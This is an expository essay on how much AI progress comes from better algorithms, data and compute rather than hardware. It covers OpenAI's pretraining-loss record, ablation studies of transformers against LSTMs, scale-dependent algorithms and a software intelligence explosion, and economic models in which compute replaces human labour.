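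This catch-up rate is the speed at which latecomers can reproduce what a leader has done. They can distil the leader's model and prepare for tests that everybody now knows. The leader had neither advantage, so the compute needed to reach a new level may not fall as fast. A translator whose job machines already do competently has reason to worry about the catch-up rate, because more and more companies will be able to afford to train such a machine. Progress at the frontier matters more for someone whose work no machine can yet do.

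The performance target researchers choose also affects the result. Epoch AI discusses an early estimate by Hernandez and Brown, who found that developers in 2020 needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Early designs can reach an easy target with more compute, so algorithms look less important. If the target is hard, an early design might need an absurd amount of compute to reach it, and algorithms then appear to account for nearly all the progress.

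Gundlach and colleagues, whom Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimated progress from the prices of openly available models. For a given quality of output, and after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found an improvement of about threefold a year. This is a gain in the efficiency of running models, and Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation. It's the most relevant rate for work that machines can already do, where the machine's running cost caps a person's pay. If a machine does a job for $10 and that cost falls threefold a year, the most a person can charge for the job three years later is 37 cents, even with no improvement in chips.

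Better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year, according to an estimate that measures a model's capability by how long a person would need for the tasks it can complete. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the multiple was four. An older study by Epoch AI found that better methods were equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by about 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

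Byrnes argues that the agreement between these figures is a coincidence. The price-based figure is about running models and Amodei's is about training them. Epoch AI's older figure, he says, mostly reflects a couple of one-off changes whose benefits grew as models got larger. He estimates that, apart from the switch to the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), better learning algorithms have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He takes Amodei's remark to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, and he can't find enough innovations to account for that. The largest he lists, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, gave perhaps a two- or threefold gain. Five others together gave less than 1.5-fold.

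Byrnes's estimate of 30 per cent excludes better data, methods for handling long texts and software tuned to particular chips, so it can be right even if the total is sixfold. In that case, most of the total would have come from those other sources or from the earlier switch to the Transformer.

A simple comparison suggests that the total is large. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, a much older model, and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. From this Epoch AI derives a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. "Several-fold a year" seems a fair summary of these estimates. Anyone who needs a single number for a forecast can run it with 3 and with 20 to see whether the conclusion changes.

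None of these estimates fully captures improvements in the training that follows pretraining, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it. The record that OpenAI released in late 2026 covers only pretraining.

### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text. If so, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, measures the source of progress more directly than any test of a particular skill.

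Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model reads some text and, at each point, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50 per cent and another 25 per cent, the two terms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04.

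OpenAI measured all its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the resulting losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for a typical correct token. The changes look small compared with the gains in what the models could do.

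Loss also began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models, leaving out a further internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

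One explanation, from the forum user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then made one or more larger training runs on hardware it already had. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw counts five or six months between that model and the one behind the mathematical results, which is enough time for a large run of three or four months.

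If gw is right, the steep line includes work that people did earlier, and extending it far into the future would be unjustified. Anthropic's record gives this account some support. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

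The shape of the curve could also come from measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat. The change couldn't by itself explain a steep fall two years later.

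OpenAI plotted loss against date, so the record doesn't show how much of the fall in loss came from compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Even in gw's account, better methods and larger runs arrived within months of each other.

### Why test scores show no such break

METR found no jump in test scores, as measured by its own capability index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the benchmark-linking method described above. One might expect such a jump if pretraining had suddenly become seven times faster. In a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that this is because models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before answering. A developer can raise test scores by improving the second ability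 with little change in loss.

Figures from Kaplan's post, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, make this plausible. The index in the last column measures general capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of the others but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

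So OpenAI's test scores could have risen steadily even as the main cause changed from reasoning in 2024 and 2025 to pretraining in 2026. METR offers this as a hypothesis. It also implies that loss is a poor proxy for effective compute during the years when reasoning improved most. A forecaster who used OpenAI's loss to calculate $A$ would have found almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3.

The rise in test scores had sped up earlier. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 a year for models that don't reason, according to Epoch AI. The forum user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), separates the trend by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Some people attributed Anthropic's speed-up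 to coding agents that help with AI development, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If coding agents did cause the speed-up, compute would have started doing part of human researchers' job.

### When outsiders overestimate compute

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also reported that Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He said public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

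Efficiency is estimated as a residual, so an error in the estimate of compute growth produces an opposite error in the estimate of efficiency growth. For the year in which effective compute grew 15-fold, suppose researchers get that figure from the improvement in test scores and a slope $k$ measured on other models. They believe training compute grew 5-fold, so they credit efficiency with 3-fold growth. The developer later reveals that the newer model used only half the compute they had assumed. Their estimate of compute growth then falls to 2.5-fold, their estimate of efficiency growth rises to 6-fold, and compute's share of the progress drops from 59 per cent to 34 per cent.

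If the researchers had overestimated the older model's compute by the same factor, the growth in compute would still have been 5-fold and the shares wouldn't change. Kaplan's correction therefore raises the estimated rate of algorithmic progress only if outsiders overestimated compute by a larger factor for recent models than for earlier ones. That could well have happened if they kept extending an old trend in compute after Anthropic had stopped following it. Epoch AI had already noticed that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute didn't grow much.

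Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier. Away from the frontier, developers' private techniques and progress shared across the industry mattered much more. The frontier result seems to contradict Kaplan's, but the regressions adjust for each model's release date, which removes much of the progress that all developers made together. They are therefore better suited to explaining why one company's model is ahead of another's than why this year's models are better than last year's. The company with the most chips could lead in any one year because of its chips, while better methods drove most of the improvement over the decade.

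### Capability has no agreed ruler

Unlike kilograms, the units of a capability score are not guaranteed to be the same size everywhere on the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets equal units only by assuming a particular S-shaped curve. A different curve could keep every model in the same order but change the distances between them. Loss has exact units, but nobody knows whether a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 adds as much ability as one from 0.8 to 0.7.

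Task length seems a more natural measure, because everyone understands minutes. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined this measure with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly increases with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon could rise quickly between 3 and 30 minutes without any change in the underlying rate of progress.

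Stretching part of an index's scale can create or remove an acceleration, which weakens any claim that progress has doubled in speed. Agreement between several indices is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train for the kinds of problem in popular tests, so the indices may all show the same acceleration. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, three of its four measures showed one. The fourth, based on a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Recent training hadn't focused on those conditions.

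The compute needed to reach a fixed score is a safer measure, because it depends only on which models reach that score, and stretching the scale doesn't change which ones do. In this respect the crude catch-up method is sounder than the more elaborate statistics, which require $k$ to be constant along the whole scale.

Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't separate the factors if they had grown together. Suppose that compute rises 5-fold and capability rises by 0.5 units every year. If $k$ is 0.3, compute explains 0.48 of those units and efficiency improves by only about 6 per cent a year. If $k$ is 0.1, compute explains 0.16 and efficiency improves 30-fold a year. Both values fit the record perfectly, and twenty more years of the same growth wouldn't show which is right. The LLaMA families help to separate the factors because Meta varied the compute within each family and kept the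 method fixed. Researchers can also do this deliberately in controlled training runs.

Even a correct value of $A$ doesn't measure what people contributed, because AI systems now help to improve the methods. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki, who says that the systems at OpenAI don't yet come up with the main ideas or run a research programme, but that they help turn an idea into something that works, with suggestions the researcher hadn't seen. If a suggestion saves compute, the saving goes into $A$ whether a person or a machine thought of it.

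## Training experiments that vary one factor at a time

Researchers who train their own models can change one factor and keep the rest fixed, as Meta did within its LLaMA families. They can also try combinations that no company has released, such as a 2019 design trained on 2025 data. Epoch AI points out that records of published models can't show what GPT-4 would have become with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Finding out would require training that model, which would be very expensive. Researchers therefore mostly experiment on very small models, and the main doubt is whether their results hold for large ones.

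Researchers usually express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 3 if the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. The gain may differ for bigger models, so it's safer to write it as a function $G(T)$ of the training compute $T$ used with the new method.

### Changing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT swapped the components of a transformer one at a time. The model had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards. They retuned the learning rate for each version and recorded how much compute that version needed to reach the same loss.

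| Change to the model or its training | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer method of adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking each token's position | 1.44 |
| A newer rule for how artificial neurons respond to input | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

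None of these changes saved as much as half the compute, and the savings shrank when the team combined them. The team built a "retro" transformer with four components in their older forms. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern version 3.55 times as efficient, but the team measured only 1.33 times. The team compares testing components separately to putting a Model T engine in an otherwise modern car. The hybrid might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, which would make the modern engine look more important than it was. Multiplying published gains for separate components is therefore likely to overstate the total.

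*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes similar tests by the University of Chicago's XLab. On a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, three improvements together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up training without changing the number of FLOP, so part of the gain may come from using the chips better. XLab also reviewed published work and concluded that the largest advances, with gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, needed a lot of compute to be effective. It didn't test that conclusion at several scales, and it classified some methods partly by whether they appeared only in the largest models.

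### Transformers against LSTMs

The MIT team did train models at several scales, to compare the transformer with the design it replaced. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same web text. In each family, the loss $L$ closely followed

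$$L - 1.9 = a\,T^{-\alpha},$$

where 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, $a$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ sets how fast loss falls as compute grows. The team found an $\alpha$ of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. For the retro transformer it was 0.089, so the newer components had hardly changed the slope.

The transformer's advantage grows substantially with compute, even though the exponents 0.067 and 0.093 are close. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to $T^{0.093/0.067}$, or $T^{1.39}$, to match a transformer trained with $T$. The gain $G(T)$ is therefore proportional to $T^{0.39}$, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the team's runs, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

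The other innovation that depended on scale was a new balance between model size and data. A developer with more compute can build a bigger model or train it on more text. Under a rule from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, a hundredfold increase in compute meant a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla rule, from 2022, the same increase in compute means roughly ten times as much of each. The team used published formulas to calculate the benefit of switching rules, without training any models. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan scaling and then the Chinchilla rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

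Extrapolating to the compute of a notable model in 2023, $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the team estimated a total gain over LSTMs of

$$3{,}360 \approx 352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6.$$

The switch to transformers accounts for the factor of 352, and the rebalancing for the 3.7. Everything else accounts for the 2.6, including a twofold gain that the team took from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the rebalancing make up 88 per cent of the total gain. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20. So most of a decade of apparently steady algorithmic progress may have come from applying two ideas at increasing scale.

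The total of 3,360 is uncertain. A 25 per cent error in the difference between the two values of $\alpha$ could put it anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP. The two innovations account for most of the gain at both ends of that range. The paper's first version put the total at 21,400, close to the 22,000 that an earlier study had inferred from published models. The revised total is about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier study's estimate, and better data or smaller innovations might account for the difference.

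Epoch AI objected that the first version extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, which stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP for LSTMs. The revised paper extrapolates nearly as far. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly any have tried with LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

### Model recipes crossed with data

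The MIT team used the same text throughout, so it couldn't measure the effect of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied both the text and the model recipe, meaning the design and the training method. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained combinations of recipes and collections with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP.

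The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2. The training text ranges from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to collections such as UltraFineWeb, which draw on the whole web and use far more sophisticated filtering, such as a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss would favor models whose training data resembled the evaluation text. The test scores were noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

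At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of about 44-fold. Data accounts for roughly two-thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which supports Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. The total gain is equivalent to less than twofold a year, well below the several-fold rates that researchers infer from published models.

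The result doesn't contradict the MIT team's. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the biggest design change came before the first year Patel and Han studied.

Data and recipes affected scores almost independently. If a newer recipe adds 3 points to a score and newer data adds 8 (invented figures), the two together add 11 if they are independent. A model that adds the two effects in this way explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the other 12 per cent includes noise as well as any interaction. Where scores rise with the logarithm of compute, adding points is equivalent to multiplying efficiency gains. At this scale, it's therefore reasonable to estimate the efficiency gains from data and recipes separately and multiply them, although this didn't work for the components of a transformer.

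Patel and Han doubt that the same split holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful data selection, while a large one may learn from nearly everything and ignore the rubbish. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than training on more text of lower average quality.

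They also think that efficiency is the wrong measure of much research on model design. As runs get bigger, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and the work becomes very slow. Many of the important innovations removed these obstacles. A fix for a problem that appears only with thousands of chips would show no gain in a small experiment, so the 3.7 figure probably understates the contribution of the people who made large runs possible.

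The 12.0 also doesn't measure how much people contribute by writing. People wrote most of the text in both the old and new collections, and the improvement came from gathering, extracting and filtering it better. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make this sort of progress by training on different data and checking the results. So data can matter a great deal to AI without creating much work for people.

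### Algorithms that need compute

The transformer doesn't fit the identity $C = A \times T$, which assumes the same proportional gain at every scale. Measured against LSTMs, a transformer's effective compute is

$$C = G(T) \times T = k\,T^{1.39},$$

with $k$ a constant. Ten times the training compute gives about 24 times the effective compute. A retrospective study that credits chips with a factor of 10 will credit algorithms with the other 2.4, even if nobody has had a new idea in the meantime. This could be part of the reason why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026, as Cotra and colleagues found, since larger runs may get more out of ideas the company already had.

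The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts designs. Their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise relative to ordinary transformers, because the paper treats the gain over those as a constant factor of 2. Both calculations are correct, but a forecaster who extends the 63 per cent rate into the future also assumes that compute will keep growing as it has.

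Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this dependence:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

Here better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$. Let $T$ be 100, in arbitrary units. Raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises $C$ from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ again to 1,000 leaves $C$ at 10,000, whereas under $C = A \times T$ it would raise $C$ to 100,000. With compute fixed, $C$ cannot exceed $T^2$. Once $A$ is above $T$, 1 per cent more compute raises $C$ by about 2 per cent.

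If the gains from algorithms depend on scale, researchers can't infer how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency from how it responds to compute, which they can measure. They often assume the two responses are equal, and the retrospective estimates do so by using the same slope $k$ for both.

In both formulas, more compute either raises the value of an improvement in algorithms or leaves it unchanged. This isn't necessarily good news for human researchers, because the extra value can go to an idea that somebody had years ago. For example, the transformer was introduced in 2017 and had become far more useful by 2023.

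Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the past may mislead. Companies were buying more and more chips, so they looked for algorithms that worked well in large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Experiments on existing algorithms cannot rule it out, because nobody has had much reason to find the algorithms it concerns.

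### Davidson's reply

The argument matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms need bigger training runs, this self-improvement could stall. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this dependence on scale makes an explosion less likely, but he thinks the effect is small, based on a guess about how companies measure progress.

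Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. The company would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the newer model with its 2025 methods, so it reports a gain of about 3.3. Part of that gain comes from the larger run. To remove that part, the company trains a model with 2026 methods and only $10^{25}$ FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5. Over a year or less, compute doesn't grow enough to distort the figure badly. The distortion is much greater if someone evaluates an algorithm after compute has grown a thousandfold, when a gain of 1.1 might have become 4.

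This is a good answer to anyone who would apply the MIT team's 88 per cent directly to a company's recent progress, but it's less reassuring about the explosion itself. The models that Davidson discusses depend on $r$, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, and predict an explosion if $r$ is above 1. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, which would lower an $r$ of 1.2 to 0.9. Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI, so even a modest correction could change the prediction. Davidson asks companies to publish the real figures, which they could get by training models with their new methods at the previous year's scale.

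Researchers also have to recognise a good algorithm before they can use it. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that weren't short of memory, and its benefits weren't obvious. Davidson has argued elsewhere that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outsiders can get.

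*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research group Forethought, adds that larger runs make such improvements easier to spot, so finding them takes less skill. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. In this way compute can substitute for a researcher's judgment, although it also makes the resulting discovery more valuable. Forethought also thinks that larger scales may make possible algorithms unlike any found so far. If an intelligence explosion began after another large increase in compute, there might therefore be more to discover than past progress suggests.

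### Which small results carry over

The case for analysing factors separately is strongest for data and model recipes at one level of compute, where Patel and Han found little interaction, and weakest for architecture and compute. In intermediate cases, an experimenter can't assume that a gain that looks constant in small models will stay constant in larger ones.

The MIT team treated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two other studies that found much larger gains, about 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute. If they are right, even more of past progress depended on scale than the 88 per cent figure implies.

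The benefit of data filtering may instead shrink as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps at small scale but that with enough compute it's best not to filter at all. Data quality can still matter above $10^{19}$ FLOP, though. In a study by Li and colleagues that the MIT team discusses, training data still made a large difference in runs of $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. The study reported a tenfold gain for its own collection, while most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Frontier runs are at least a thousand times larger than any that Patel and Han trained, and nobody has published the same grid of experiments at that size.

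The training that turns a language model into a reasoning system is even harder to test this way. It rewards correct solutions, so a model that almost never finds one has little to learn from. Forethought expects the benefits to grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence that they do. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. A careful experiment in 2019 might therefore have found no gain from it.

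## Economic models in which compute can do all human work

Until now, people have supplied the ideas that make extra compute useful. Some economists have modeled what would happen to wages if no more of these ideas were needed because known algorithms could turn compute into any kind of valuable work. Their models can't show whether this will happen, but they do show which assumptions determine how workers would fare.

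### Restrepo's two premises

In Restrepo's model, people and machines can both do each type of work. The amount completed is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the human labour and $Q$ the compute devoted to it, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If $\alpha$ is infinite, nobody has an algorithm for the work.

His first premise is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as $\alpha$ becoming finite and settling at a fixed value for every type of work. His second is that total compute grows without limit. A finite $\alpha$ can still be large, so a machine may be able to do a job long before it's worth using one.

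Restrepo applies the first premise even to therapy. He argues that an always-available system with enough compute and perfect information about the patient could make up for the missing human touch. A high $\alpha$ represents the extra compute this would take. For physical work, he reinterprets $Q$ as a bundle of compute and energy.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount or price of that work grows without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics, science and national security as examples. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount and price of that work stay bounded. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality and customer support, though he says the boundary between the two categories will depend on what people want in future.

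He proves that machines will eventually do some of every type of bottleneck work. This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines should specialise.

An invented economy needs both designs, $D$, and inspections, $I$, and its output is $Y = \sqrt{D \times I}$. It has 100 people, each of whom can complete one design or one inspection a day. A machine uses one unit of compute for a design and ten for an inspection. People have a comparative advantage in inspections, because each inspection displaces one design if a person does it and ten if a machine does.

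With 1,000 units of compute or fewer, specialisation works, with machines designing and people inspecting. But suppose compute grows to 9,000 units and the division of labour stays the same. Machines now produce 9,000 designs a day, but people still do only 100 inspections, so an extra inspection would add 4.74 units of output. The ten units of compute needed to do that inspection add only 0.53 units when used for design. Any firm can therefore profit by moving machines into inspection, and firms will do so until the two amounts are equal.

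| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 316 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 1,581 | 1.58 | 10% |
| 99,000 | 15,811 | 1.58 | 1% |

People still specialise in inspections, as comparative advantage predicts, but the machines do both jobs. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory doesn't require both sides to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

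### From multiplication to addition

Up to 1,000 units, compute and labour multiply each other. Output is $\sqrt{Q \times L}$, and more compute raises the wage, so the two are economic complements. After that, an inspector simply saves ten units of compute, which the economy can use elsewhere. Output becomes

$$Y = 0.158\,(Q + 10L),$$

and extra compute no longer affects the wage.

Restrepo shows that this happens with any production function that has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck, output tends to

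$$Y = A\Big(Q + \sum_s C_s H_s\Big).$$

Here $A$ is the output from one more unit of compute, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $C_s$ is their compute-equivalent value, the compute needed to replace one of them in their most compute-intensive work. Competition sets their wage at $A \times C_s$. Output keeps growing with $Q$ but the wage doesn't, so labour's share tends to zero.

This limit also applies to supplementary work. Firms leave some of it to people only because an extra unit is worth less than the compute needed to produce it, so it pays less than its compute-equivalent value. Firms will still automate some supplementary jobs. Customer support, for example, may be inessential to growth, but firms will automate it if a machine can do it with very little compute.

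Restrepo called his paper *We Won't be Missed* because labour's share falls. If half the inspectors in the last row of the table stopped working, output would fall by 0.5 per cent.

### A bound on labour's share, in numbers

Once machines can do all bottleneck work, labour's share of output can't exceed

$$\frac{H}{Q + H},$$

where $H$ is the compute-equivalent value of everyone's work added together. As an illustration, suppose that 8 billion people are each worth $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, which makes $H$ equal to $8 \times 10^{25}$. Restrepo puts the world's machine compute at $10^{21}$ FLOP per second. People then have 80,000 times as much as machines, and the bound is 99.999 per cent, which is no constraint at all. If machine compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it catches up after

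$$\frac{\ln 80{,}000}{\ln 2.5} \approx 12 \text{ years}.$$

The bound is 89 per cent after ten years, 50 per cent after about twelve, 8 per cent after fifteen and below 0.1 per cent after twenty. These figures aren't a forecast of labour's share, because people can earn more than their compute-equivalent value until algorithms can do all bottleneck work.

The starting figure is out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. At peak speed, these could do $2$ to $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations per second, depending on numerical precision. Starting from this range would cut the twelve years to eight or nine. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that such totals are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. Buyers also hadn't installed all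 of the chips.

The growth rate is doubtful too. The figure of 2.5, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is for growth in the computing power sold each quarter, whereas the total stock tripled in 2025. Growth at either rate may not last, because annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion, almost 1 per cent of world output. If spending stopped rising and chips' performance per dollar kept rising by 49 per cent a year, as it has since 2023, catching up would take more than 25 years. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that even this improvement will continue. Annual gains in ordinary microprocessors fell from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent by 2018, and AI chips face the same physical limits.

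Estimates of the brain's computing power vary even more. Carlsmith's range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second gives between 5 and 15 years.

The most doubtful step is using the brain's computation as a person's compute-equivalent value. Pay depends on how much compute a machine needs to do the job, not on how much a brain uses. A multiplication takes a computer one operation and a person billions, so a human calculator's compute-equivalent value is one operation per multiplication. In other jobs a machine may need far more compute than a brain. The illustration also counts children and retired people, and assumes everyone works day and night.

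Counting the AI systems that chips can run requires no estimate of the brain's compute. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. The first range equals 0.4 to 2 per cent of the world's population, but nobody knows how many people's work one agent would do.

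Compute-equivalent value also changes as algorithms improve. According to the same Epoch AI page, the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Restrepo assumes that such progress eventually stops. Until then, its effect on wages depends on which kinds of work it affects. If every $\alpha$ halves, a unit of compute produces twice as much and each worker is worth half as many units, so wages stay the same. A worker's wage falls when $\alpha$ falls faster for her work than for everyone else's. Labour's share falls in both cases.

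### What limits the transition

Restrepo considers two paths to this economy. Either firms know how to automate a job but don't yet have enough compute to make it worthwhile, or compute is plentiful but firms lack the algorithm.

The table shows the path limited by compute. Firms know all along how to automate inspections, but doing so is profitable only after compute passes 1,000 units. By then the wage has reached 1.58, where it stays. Pay is less steady for people with several tasks. Firms first automate the task that needs the least compute, and pay falls while workers gradually move to the other tasks, then recovers. Total wages rise throughout, provided that more of one type of work raises the value of the others.

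Now suppose that nobody discovers how to automate inspections until compute has reached 9,000 units. Until then, people do all the inspections, and their wage rises to 4.74. When the algorithm is discovered, the wage falls to 1.58 and output rises from 949 to 1,581. The workers lose two-thirds of their pay, although they are no worse off than if the algorithm had existed from the start. If the discovery comes later, the wage rises higher beforehand and then falls further.

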